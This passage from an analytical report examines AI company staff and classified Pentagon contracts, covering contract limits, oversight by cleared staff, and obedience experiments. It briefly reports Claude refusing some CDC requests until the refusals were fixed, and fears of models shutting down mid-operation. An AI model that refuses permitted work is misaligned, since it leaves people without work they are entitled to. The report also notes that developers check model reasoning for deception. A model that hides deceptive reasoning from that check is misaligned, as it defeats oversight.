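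None of these reports shows that Claude helped select the school. Amodei's answer is believable because it matches what Lin found about the company's access. It also means that nobody at Anthropic could tell employees whether their work had contributed to the deaths. Journalists with government sources could tell them more about the military's use of Claude than Amodei could.

Even clear confirmation that a model had proposed the target might not have given the employees a contractual objection. If officers reviewed and approved the target, the department could say that using a model to propose it was not autonomous warfare.

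### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its agreement on February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline, and defended it publicly the next day. It announced three "red lines" and published extracts from the contract, which it amended on March 2. The contract language is narrower than the red lines.

| OpenAI's public limit | What the published contract language says |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | The department shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
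| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system will not direct them independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | The system will not take over decisions that require a person's approval under the same authorities |

In the second and third rows, OpenAI's limit is only as strict as the government's own rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing those laws and policies later. Tillipman points out that nobody can assess this promise without the full text of the contract.

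OpenAI also relies on a technical limit. The department can reach the model only through a cloud service, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon or on nearby equipment. Cloud-only access makes some weapons impractical, but a model in a data center can still suggest whom to attack, as Claude reportedly did.

In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's protections were "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just replaced Anthropic. OpenAI also made a fair criticism of Anthropic's approach when it said that other developers relied mainly on usage policies, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two limits on the Pentagon.

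### What OpenAI's staff changed

Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Many users abandoned ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of the App Store. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Three days after signing the contract, OpenAI announced new terms. The limit on surveillance now covered personal information bought from commercial sources. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can lawfully buy such data and analyze it with AI. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

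Tillipman attributes these changes to the public backlash, including the letter, and the speed of the amendment supports that explanation. The employees' influence is harder to judge because customers were leaving at the same time. Still, uncleared staff helped to change the rules for classified work. They could do this without knowing about any secret use because OpenAI had published some of the contract's wording.

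The new terms still give the department considerable discretion. If a search for a foreign target also produced a profile of an American, officials could say they had not "intentionally" used the system for domestic surveillance. Tillipman warns that without a clear definition of surveillance, this word could undo the prohibition.

OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned because of the agreement, but OpenAI kept the contract. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Unlike Joseph Rotblat in 1944, she could explain publicly why she was leaving, because she was objecting to published terms.

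More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also supported Anthropic in court. Hours after the company sued, they filed an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness and discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Lin cited the brief as evidence that the government's measures would deter speech, but the government had not disputed that point, so the brief probably made little difference to her decision. OpenAI and Google employees filed another brief in Washington, where Anthropic lost.

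The signers had a practical interest in a competitor's right to refuse, because an employer that fears a government blacklist has one more reason to overrule staff who object to a military contract.

### What cleared employees could see

The contract amendment that The Intercept obtained allows OpenAI's cleared engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations. An engineer there might see what officers ask the model, what data they give it, and whether anyone checks its answers before acting on them. Nobody at Anthropic could see any of this from the company's own systems.

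The amendment describes the engineers' job as helping government staff install and use the system. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain who watches for misuse, but the government blacked out the whole section. The documents released on Google and xAI have no such section. This may not mean much, because the government had not yet released those two companies' agreements for classified networks.

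OpenAI's cleared safety researchers might instead see alerts from the classifiers that scan prompts and answers for misuse. These alerts could reveal patterns that an engineer in one office would miss, but they would often lack context. A request to summarize someone's movements could be lawful intelligence work or illegal surveillance, depending on who the person is and how the agency got the data. OpenAI says its system lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. This claim seems too strong for surveillance, because the prompt may not contain the facts that determine whether the use is allowed.

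The need-to-know rule would divide these employees further. Suppose OpenAI had 20 cleared people, and each had a 20% chance of objecting to a harmful use they knew about. If all 20 knew, the chance of at least one objection would be about 99%. If they worked in pairs at ten headquarters and only one pair knew, the chance would fall to 36%. These figures are invented. OpenAI has not said how many people it will send or how it will divide them.

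### Whom they could tell, and who chooses them

A cleared engineer who saw a breach of the contract could tell an officer at the same headquarters, or a cleared colleague with a need to know. Telling OpenAI's management would be harder. Unless the executives who could terminate the contract had access to the secret facts, the engineer could tell them only that something was wrong. Google's cleared team in Israel was in the same position.

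The engineer could also approach an inspector general or a congressional committee, though it is uncertain whether the law would protect them. Termination might come too late, since, as Tillipman notes, the misuse would already have happened. The *Washington Post* reported that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

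OpenAI can choose whom to put forward, but the government decides who gets a clearance and which programs they may enter. People who dislike military work are less likely to volunteer. A command could ask OpenAI to replace an engineer it found troublesome, and the company would have a commercial reason to agree. Microsoft's experience in Israel also suggests that people who work closely with a military customer, or have served in that military, may come to share the military's view of the work. The safety researchers might be more independent if OpenAI chose them for their judgment and gave them a manager outside the sales and deployment teams, but it has not said whether it will.

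Altman told staff at a company meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions," explaining that the Pentagon wanted OpenAI's technical expertise but not its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. The Pentagon would probably listen to an engineer who reported that the model kept mistaking schools for barracks, since no commander wants that error, but an engineer who thought a campaign was immoral would have no recognized standard to appeal to. Cleared staff are therefore a useful check on malfunctions, and perhaps on breaches of the contract, but a much weaker one on harmful uses that the government considers lawful.

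OpenAI staff have the most leverage through the company's control of the safeguards. If OpenAI really keeps "full discretion" over them, its staff could block a prohibited use without first winning an argument or ending the contract. The Justice Department officials were in a similar position in 2004, when the White House wanted their signature.

But the Pentagon has shown that it dislikes suppliers with this sort of power. Two of the documents that The Intercept obtained would have required OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals. The department and OpenAI said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such requirement. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court's majority held that a supplier that manipulates a product to deny some of its functions can be a risk, even if its intentions are good. Under that reading, a safeguard that blocked a lawful military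 request could get OpenAI labeled a risk too. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat.

### Should elected governments decide?

The Pentagon argues that voters choose a president to command the armed forces, while no one elects a software company or its engineers. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Staff who have never seen the intelligence behind a mission are poorly placed to judge it, and voters can't remove them if they're wrong. Altman made a related point, saying it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

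The appeals court also took seriously the practical danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A smaller failure of this kind had already occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them like hardware (NPR, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The department therefore has to trust the supplier, and one of the lawyers spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting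 in court arguments*, 2026).

These are good reasons not to let a supplier, or one of its engineers, secretly interfere with a lawful mission, but much weaker reasons to punish a company for declining to sell. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that does not trust a model can stop buying it. Even Thayer (2026), who defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business. People who have run the military are also divided. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief for Anthropic in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

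The appeal to elected government also assumes that elected officials know how the military uses AI. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that Congress and the public often cannot see whether the military's use of AI follows the laws of war. Congress has not written specific rules for many of these uses. In practice, the department's own lawyers often decide what counts as "lawful". In 2001, a single lawyer's opinion was enough to start years of warrantless surveillance.

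Employees who report a possible crime to a congressional committee do not overrule elected officials and may give them information they would not otherwise get, as James Comey apparently gave President Bush when they met in 2004.

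## Google staff and the 2026 classified Gemini agreement

Google's employees had some warning of their company's classified agreement, whereas OpenAI's could object to theirs only after the company had signed it. In April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Google was negotiating a similar agreement for its Gemini models, and hundreds of employees wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai asking him to reject it. Google signed the agreement the day they sent the letter.

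### The letter of April 27

Early reports put the number of signers at more than 560 (The Next Web, *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*) and more than 600 (AFP). An anonymous researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, told Nolan that the number had reached about 1,000 by early May. That was fewer than the nearly 4,000 who signed the Maven petition in 2018, but the new signers included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. Two-thirds let the organizers use their names. The others asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, The Next Web reported.

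The signers told Pichai that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses, according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. Szilard made a similar appeal to the Chicago scientists in 1945, but he thought they had a duty to speak because they knew about the bomb. The Google signers felt responsible even though they would not know how the Pentagon used Gemini. They also warned of "irreparable damage to Google's reputation, business, and role in the world", according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*.

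The signers asked Pichai to refuse only classified workloads. Their request did not cover unclassified networks, where the Pentagon had offered Gemini to all its personnel since December 2025. One organizer wanted Google to reject classified workloads "entirely for now", which left room for a later agreement if someone found a way to check how the military used the model.

### An objection to not knowing

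The signers wrote their letter before Gemini was on the Pentagon's classified networks, so they had no misuse there to object to. They considered some possible uses unacceptable, such as lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and argued that nobody at Google would learn of such uses on a classified network or be able to stop them. They concluded that refusing all classified work was "the only way to guarantee that Google does not become associated with such harms", according to the letter as quoted in News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*.

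Google's managers seem to have shared some of these worries. According to the organizers, the company had proposed contract language to keep Gemini out of domestic mass surveillance and out of autonomous weapons that lacked appropriate human control. The employees replied that Google could not enforce such language, since Pentagon policy prohibits outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. The two sides mainly disagreed about how much Google could rely on a promise it couldn't verify. Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer in London who signed the letter, said the main response had been to ask staff to trust their leaders to sign good contracts.

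The signers' conclusion follows if Google needs a guarantee, but that very high standard would also rule out selling Gemini to any other customer that runs it on disconnected machines. A manager could reasonably accept some risk for the benefits of the work. The signers' case is stronger for the military than for most customers because the worst military uses are much more harmful.

The objection does not depend on distrusting the government. AI developers look for signs of deception in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Google's specialists could not do this on a closed military network, so even a well-meaning commander would lose that protection unless the military trained its own people to do this monitoring.

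### What Google agreed to

Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) provides the best evidence for when Google signed the agreement, citing a person familiar with the matter who put it at 4 p.m. on Monday, April 27. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) had reported the staff letter shortly after noon that day, Washington time. Google therefore signed within hours of the letter becoming public, far too soon for the letter to have had much influence on the terms. The Information reported the agreement on Tuesday. The Pentagon announced its agreements for classified networks on May 1, which can make it seem that Google signed several days later than it did.

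The Information also reported the agreement's terms, which Reuters could not verify, according to The Jerusalem Post. Under the reported terms, the Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", and Google has no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Both parties agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. This wording covers the same subjects as the language Google had reportedly proposed, but experts told Nolan that it places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

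Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove a safeguard that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. He and another outside expert thought Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's. Bullock also cautioned that the public had seen less of OpenAI's contract than of Google's, so other clauses might undermine OpenAI's protections.

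Google confirmed to Bloomberg that it had amended an existing contract to give the Pentagon API access, which lets the department's software send requests to Google's models. A spokesperson called this a responsible approach because it did not involve building special models for the military. That limits Google's involvement, but a standard model can still help to choose a target. The term "API access" also doesn't specify who can read the requests, and Google can't read them if the servers are inside a closed government network.

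Google told its staff less than it told the press. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Patricia Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, defended the company's defense work in an internal memo on Tuesday without directly confirming that the contract existed. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the agreement, and that some had not heard of the letter. Google left its staff to learn of the contract from the news. Government secrecy does not explain that, though it might explain why the company could not describe the military's uses of Gemini.

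In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to AI companies for more information about their terms because she feared that "all lawful use" would permit mass surveillance of Americans and weapons with little human oversight.

### Is most classified work routine?

The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the company helps government agencies with logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defense of critical infrastructure. Most classified work may well be of this kind, since armed forces spend far more time moving supplies and reading documents than choosing targets. If so, refusing all classified work would mean giving up a great deal of harmless or useful work to avoid a small amount of harm.

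But the spokesperson described Google's work on "both classified and non-classified projects" and did not specify which tasks were classified. Officials also use classified networks for mission planning and weapons targeting. Even a small share of the requests could matter. In a hypothetical case where the Pentagon sent Gemini a million requests and one in a thousand concerned whom to attack, there would be a thousand such requests. Google's managers may be no more able than its engineers to find out the real figures.

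Google's withdrawal from a Pentagon contest in February shows what its reviewers can do when they know a project's purpose. The $100 million contest was to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. On February 11, after its entry had advanced, Google told the government that it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that an internal ethics review preceded the decision. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed.

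The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the ethics review contributed to Google's withdrawal. The April letter played no part, because Google had withdrawn more than ten weeks earlier. The reviewers could judge a specific request because the Pentagon had described what it wanted, including a later stage called "launch to termination". Under an agreement for any lawful purpose, they would have no such description of an individual classified use.

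### Would a less careful supplier step in?

OpenAI, Palantir and xAI stayed in the drone contest after Google left. This fits a common argument against refusing military work, which is that another company will do it anyway, perhaps with less care. Sam Altman made a version of this prediction to OpenAI's staff.

The effect of a refusal is the difference between what happens with Google and what happens with its replacement. If there is a 90% chance that another company supplies an equally capable model on equal terms, Google's refusal prevents only a tenth of the expected harm and gives up a tenth of the expected benefit. If the replacement is more careless, refusing could make things worse.

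The evidence that another company would replace Google is strong. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply classified networks, and other companies had taken over Google's part of Maven. Turner, the DeepMind researcher whose campaign is described below, concedes that xAI would have supplied its model regardless of what Google did.

There is much less evidence that the replacement would be less careful. Under the published terms, Google accepted weaker limits than OpenAI, so the Pentagon could have relied on a supplier with stricter terms if Google had refused. A supplier also has few chances to be careful once its model is on a network it can't see. It can test the model thoroughly beforehand and refuse to remove safeguards, but Google reportedly gave up the option to refuse. The argument would be stronger if Gemini made fewer mistakes than its competitors in military work, but the public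 can't compare them.

Each new supplier also makes it easier for the Pentagon to do without the others. When Google signed, it weakened Anthropic's position and any attempt by OpenAI to insist on its own limits. The Pentagon might have found it much harder to replace several companies that refused together than to replace one, but by April 27 it was too late for a joint refusal. Anthropic had already lost its place, and OpenAI and xAI had signed. Google could cite their contracts to justify its own, and the next company could cite Google's. By refusing, Google would also have risked the same treatment as Anthropic, which would have been expensive for a company with so many government customers.

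Some signers may have cared more about their own part in the harm than about the total harm. They wrote about what Google might "become associated with". Someone who does not want to help choose targets has a reason to refuse even if a competitor would do the same work. But such a refusal protects the employee's integrity more than it protects the people who might be targeted.

### Alex Turner's campaign

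The fullest account from inside the company is Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Turner published it after leaving his job as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. It is one participant's account and does not include responses from the colleagues he criticizes.

Turner began in January 2026, after Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed at least two people. He wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the parts of the department involved. He thought Google had learned to withstand petitions and sit-ins and would lose little if a hundred ordinary engineers left. He thought a few people whom Google could not easily replace might have more influence, and that perhaps one would be enough. He also thought large groups were vulnerable because Google could offer some members bonuses to stay, and the others, no longer sure who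 would hold firm, might give up.

Turner decided to contact Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. In 2018 Dean had signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. When Turner wrote to him in February, Dean suggested contacting Pichai, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Thomas Kurian, who ran the cloud business. None of the three replied.

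Later that month the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, and Turner shifted his attention to military contracts. He posted in an internal discussion channel and privately approached the colleagues who marked his message with a heart. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed a petition asking Dean to use his influence. The signers asked for protections only for Americans, to match Anthropic's limits, and Turner later regretted asking for so little.

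Turner also looked for help outside Google. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher and campaigner against autonomous weapons, agreed on stage at a conference to seek a statement from the association he led and promised a poll of its members. According to Turner, the association neither issued a statement nor polled its members.

In March senior managers assured Turner that Google would not accept "all lawful use" terms. He doubted this because the Pentagon had given its AI contractors until early July to accept them. Dean signed the court brief supporting Anthropic after Turner approached him, and the two met for lunch on March 17. Turner had written a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an oversight body, and suggested that Dean lead the body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has not said what else they discussed.

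On April 1 Turner sent a message about the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy employees. Turner eventually spoke to some of their junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. He asked the senior employees for a decision and heard nothing more. He then signed the April letter, although he did not think refusing all classified work was the right limit. At 11:45 p.m. he learned from a group on the private messaging app Signal that Google had signed the agreement.

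Other reporting supports parts of this account. When the agreement became public, Nolan reported Turner's post on X saying he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this", and *The New York Times* had covered the petition. Turner's conclusion that Dean never threatened to resign is less secure. He infers it from the lack of any binding limits in the contract, but Dean might have made the threat and failed. Turner mentions another senior person who worked hard to stop the agreement, and that effort had no visible effect on the terms either.

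Turner had good reason to seek out someone the company could not easily replace. In 2004 President Bush changed the surveillance program when a few senior officials were ready to resign. But those officials had decided for themselves that the program was unlawful, while Turner needed to persuade Dean. His plan gave up the advantage of numbers and depended on one man being willing to risk his position. Turner also avoided journalists during the campaign because he wanted to achieve change from inside. This probably helped him get senior colleagues to listen, but he gave up the publicity that had made Maven so damaging for Google.

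Turner argues that Dean, Hassabis and other signers of the 2018 pledge should explain how they can stay at Google, admit that they no longer hold to the pledge, or leave. They could reply that supplying a general-purpose model is different from supporting a weapon. Turner thinks a company that has given up the right to restrict the buyer cannot use its ignorance as an excuse. The pledge does not settle this, because it prohibits support for autonomous weapons without defining how much a supplier must know. Employees who want a promise to cover classified work would need to include that definition.

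### Did fear of protest make the Pentagon hesitate?

*The New York Times* reported on March 18 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. Two people familiar with the discussions attributed this to the company's withdrawal from Maven. A former official said the employees' court brief for Anthropic had added to the concern, and that some officials feared Google might back out again. Turner had recruited eight of the 18 Google DeepMind employees who signed the brief, including Dean, and he believes this increased the hesitation.

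The report is plausible because the Pentagon was then treating Anthropic as a risk, which gave officials reason to look closely at another supplier with a history of protest. They evidently still remembered the 2018 petition, even though Google had since fired activists and dropped its ban on weapons work. Staff protests can make a customer cautious long after the protesters have lost influence over their employer.

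Still, the evidence comes from a few unnamed people and does not show how long the hesitation lasted. The Pentagon also had a practical reason to wait. In March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the negotiations, told Bloomberg that the department would "start with unclassified because that's where most of the users are". He said talks about classified use were already under way. Google signed less than six weeks after the *Times* report, so staff pressure may have delayed the agreement by weeks but did not stop it.

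Fear of protest might even have made the terms worse from the employees' point of view, because a buyer who worries that a supplier's staff will rebel has good reason to insist that the supplier can't veto decisions or keep safeguards the buyer dislikes. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and the Pentagon would probably have asked for much the same terms anyway. It had been demanding "any lawful use" terms from all its AI suppliers since January, before the Google employees signed the brief.

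### Resignations and a union

Far fewer employees have publicly linked their departure to the Gemini agreement than resigned over Maven. Turner left on June 9 without another job. The same month René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, resigned in a letter to colleagues headed "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass". TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* reports that he wrote that the decision to allow classified use had made his departure "unavoidable". eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) reports that he also criticized the company's retreat from its environmental commitments, so the agreement was not his only reason.

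Dean left Google by early August. Turner welcomed this as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon. Even if Dean left because of the agreement, he left more than three months after Google signed it and without publicly demanding any change. His departure therefore can't show whether a threat to leave in April would have worked, as Turner's plan required.

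Sofia Liguori resigned in October. Biddle reports that she had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. She stopped working the day after the agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday. She objected to Google's contracts with both Israel and the Pentagon, and she told colleagues in her resignation letter that she no longer expected general-purpose AI to benefit society. Biddle contrasts her with a wave of other AI researchers who quit because they feared that AI might turn against humanity, so their resignations are not evidence of opposition to the Gemini agreement.

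None of these departures is publicly known to have changed the contract. Google's agreement attracted less public attention than OpenAI's, which OpenAI had quickly amended. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told *Fortune* that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher agreed that automation was making protest harder. If they are right, employees who build AI are helping to reduce their own leverage over how others use it.

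DeepMind's staff in Britain have tried to rebuild some of that leverage through a union. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported on May 5 that they had launched a bid to form the first union at a leading AI laboratory. A union could negotiate for members who are afraid to sign a letter, and a joint refusal to work could be harder for Google to handle than a few separate resignations. Members would still not know how the Pentagon used Gemini, but they could bargain over the terms on which Google supplies the model.

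## Experiments and case data on people who see only part of a harm

The Google employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai in April 2026 felt responsible for uses of Gemini that they would never see. Most people might not. Someone doing compartmentalized work may stay silent because they don't know about a harm, or because they suspect it but feel that someone else is responsible. Psychologists and economists have studied how people behave when another person delivers the harm, and when they can avoid learning about it. Their participants were mostly students and members of the public, so the results apply to engineers only by analogy.

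### Milgram's side task

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, recruited members of the public for what he called a study of memory. The experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, with the shocks rising from 15 to 450 volts. The learner, an actor who received no shocks, demanded to be released at 150 volts and screamed at 285. Whenever the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. Twenty-five of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

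In a less famous variation, the participant only read out the word test while another person, secretly working for Milgram, gave the shocks. This time 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. According to *The Perils of Obedience*, they excused themselves by saying that the responsibility belonged to the man at the switch. Milgram thought this arrangement was common in modern societies, where a person is often "only an intermediate link in a chain of actions".

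Having an obedient partner may explain part of the increase. But when two of Milgram's assistants openly pressed the participant to give the shocks himself, only 29 of 40 went to the end, so the side task probably contributed too. These figures come from *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014), which used Milgram's archived records to compare 21 versions of the experiment.

| Participant's position | Went to 450 volts |
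|---|---|
| Gives shocks to a learner in the next room who does not cry out | 26 of 40 |
| Gives shocks to a learner in the next room who screams | 25 of 40 |
| Gives shocks to a learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Reads the test while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |

An engineer who trains a model that officers then use to choose targets is somewhat like the person reading the test, because both contribute to a harm that someone else completes. But Milgram's participants could hear the screams, so the variation shows that people will often keep contributing to a harm they know about. It can't show what people do when they don't know. The participants also had only about an hour to decide, with an experimenter beside them, and could have walked out without losing a job. An engineer has more to lose by refusing, but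 also has months to think and colleagues to consult.

In Milgram's experiments, participants who heard the learner scream obeyed almost as often as those whose learner was silent, while having the learner in the room cut obedience sharply. This gives little reason to hope that a little more information would make employees object. Even AI company employees with security clearances will rarely be near the people a military system harms. Obedience also fell when the experimenter left the room, but employees will usually be much closer to their managers than to the people harmed.

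The behavior of other participants had a far larger effect. When two fellow teachers, both actors, refused to continue, only four of 40 participants went to 450 volts. Compartmentalization can hide such refusals as well as the harm. When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, his colleagues heard only that he was rejoining his family. At Google in 2018, many employees knew that nine engineers had refused to build the air gap, and the refusal helped start larger protests.

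Haslam and colleagues caution that many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and someone who thinks the learner is acting has no moral reason to stop. Recordings also show that the experimenter often pushed people harder than the published script allowed. But obedience was also high in a recent experiment with a lower maximum of 150 volts. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 people in the standard role pressed every switch.

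Milgram compared his participants to Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organized the deportation of Jews to extermination camps, and portrayed him as a man at a desk, shielded from the consequences of his work. *Shock Treatment* summarizes later historical research suggesting that such officials knew exactly what they were doing and believed in it. People in the middle of a chain may therefore comply because they approve of the goal. The same may be true of some Microsoft employees in Israel who worked with Unit 8200.

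### People who pass on orders

In 1974 the psychologists Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann published a version of Milgram's experiment with Australian students. Some students gave the shocks, while others only passed the experimenter's orders to the person who did. About 54% of those who passed on orders continued to the end, compared with 28% of those who gave the shocks. A manager who forwards a military customer's request to engineers is in a similar position to the students who passed on orders, except that the students knew the orders would lead to shocks.

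In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of disbelief by using real, mildly painful shocks. They recruited 40 people for one study and 48 for another. Each participant watched a live video of another volunteer's hand and sent orders to a third person, who pressed the button. Every shock earned the participant five euro cents. In some rounds, participants decided for themselves whether to order a shock. In others, the experimenter demanded one on half of the 60 trials, and participants had to pass the order on.

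Participants rated their own responsibility at about 56% when they passed on orders and at 76% to 86% when they made the decision. Those who felt more responsible also ordered fewer shocks when they were free to choose. This doesn't prove that feeling responsible restrained them, because kinder people may both feel more responsible and order fewer shocks.

The lower sense of responsibility did not lead to much more harm. In the first study, people ordered about 24 shocks when they could choose and passed on about 25 of the 30 that the experimenter demanded. The gap was somewhat larger in the second study, at about 22 and 28. In each study, ten people refused at least some of the orders. Being an intermediary therefore weakened people's sense of responsibility without removing it, though they risked only a few cents and the experimenter's disapproval by refusing.

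The researchers also replaced the person who pressed the button with a simple robot. In the second study, participants felt more responsible when they gave orders to the robot (86%) than to a human (76%), perhaps because they could not share the blame with a machine. The first study found no clear difference. If the effect is real, automation might leave fewer people in a chain of command but make each of them feel more responsible. A language model that recommends targets could have the opposite effect, because an officer can blame a recommendation more easily than a device that only presses a button.

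Suppliers' cleared staff may include veterans, so it matters whether military training changes these reactions. Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* reports an experiment in which 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians both felt less agency over their actions under orders. The two groups did not differ significantly, but they were too small to rule out a moderate difference. In another study, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, cadets who disobeyed an order felt less agency over that choice than civilians did. The researchers suggest that disobeying may be a more complicated decision for cadets.

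All of Caspar's participants could see the victim's hand twitch. The engineers who maintain a model on a closed network see much less, so these experiments probably apply more to the few employees who work alongside a military customer than to the thousands who do not.

### Choosing not to look

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes an experiment, published by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang in 2007, in which people could learn for free whether their choice would hurt someone. Each participant chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. In the ordinary version, they knew that a stranger would get $1 under A and $5 under B. Of 19 people, 74% gave up a dollar so the stranger would get $5.

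In the hidden version, the stranger's payments had a 50% chance of being swapped, which would make A better for both people. Participants could click a button to find out. Of 32 participants, 44% never clicked, and 86% of those chose A, which paid them $6. Among those who clicked and learned that A would hurt the stranger, only 25% chose it.

Dana and colleagues concluded that many people want to feel fair more than they want to be fair, and use ignorance as an excuse. Spiekermann suggests more charitably that some participants may sincerely believe they owe a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. An engineer might likewise say that nobody has shown their work to be harmful. Spiekermann argues that people still have a duty to find out when doing so is easy and could change what they ought to do.

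Other researchers have repeated the result many times. Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009) confirmed it with a double-blind design. Linh Vu and colleagues' *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) combined 56 treatment effects, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. They found that 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and that altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points.

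The share of people who stayed ignorant varied widely around the average, from 16% to 73% across the 14 studies that Grossman and Hua (2025) compare in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*. Some of those people were probably not paying attention. The share fell sharply in an experiment that showed people the information unless they chose to hide it. People also looked more often when looking cost less.

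Employees outside a compartment can't click a button to reveal what they're missing, so the 40% figure can't be used to estimate how many of them would look if they could. It applies better to information already within reach, such as a published contract, a news report or a colleague's explanation. If 20 people could find out about a harmful use, eight choose not to, and each informed person has a one-in-200 chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection falls from about 10% to about 6%. If 40% of 1,000 people choose not to find out, the chance falls only from 99% to 95%. Willful ignorance therefore reduces the chance of an objection by a larger proportion when secrecy has already made the informed group small.

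Outside the laboratory, trying to find out can also hurt a company, as Anthropic's reported question about the Venezuela raid showed, so a manager who decides not to ask may be protecting the company rather than their own self-image. The experiments were designed to remove this kind of risk, so they can't show how much of the silence inside AI companies comes from self-deception and how much from fear.

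People can be less inclined to avoid the truth when someone else might reveal it. In an experiment by Lind and colleagues (2019), 94% of participants chose to look at the information when they knew another person might show it to them anyway. But Grossman and Hua note that this possibility does not always have that effect. If the effect carries over to companies, press coverage may encourage managers to investigate before journalists do. Secret networks weaken that pressure because managers can reasonably expect most uses never to become public.

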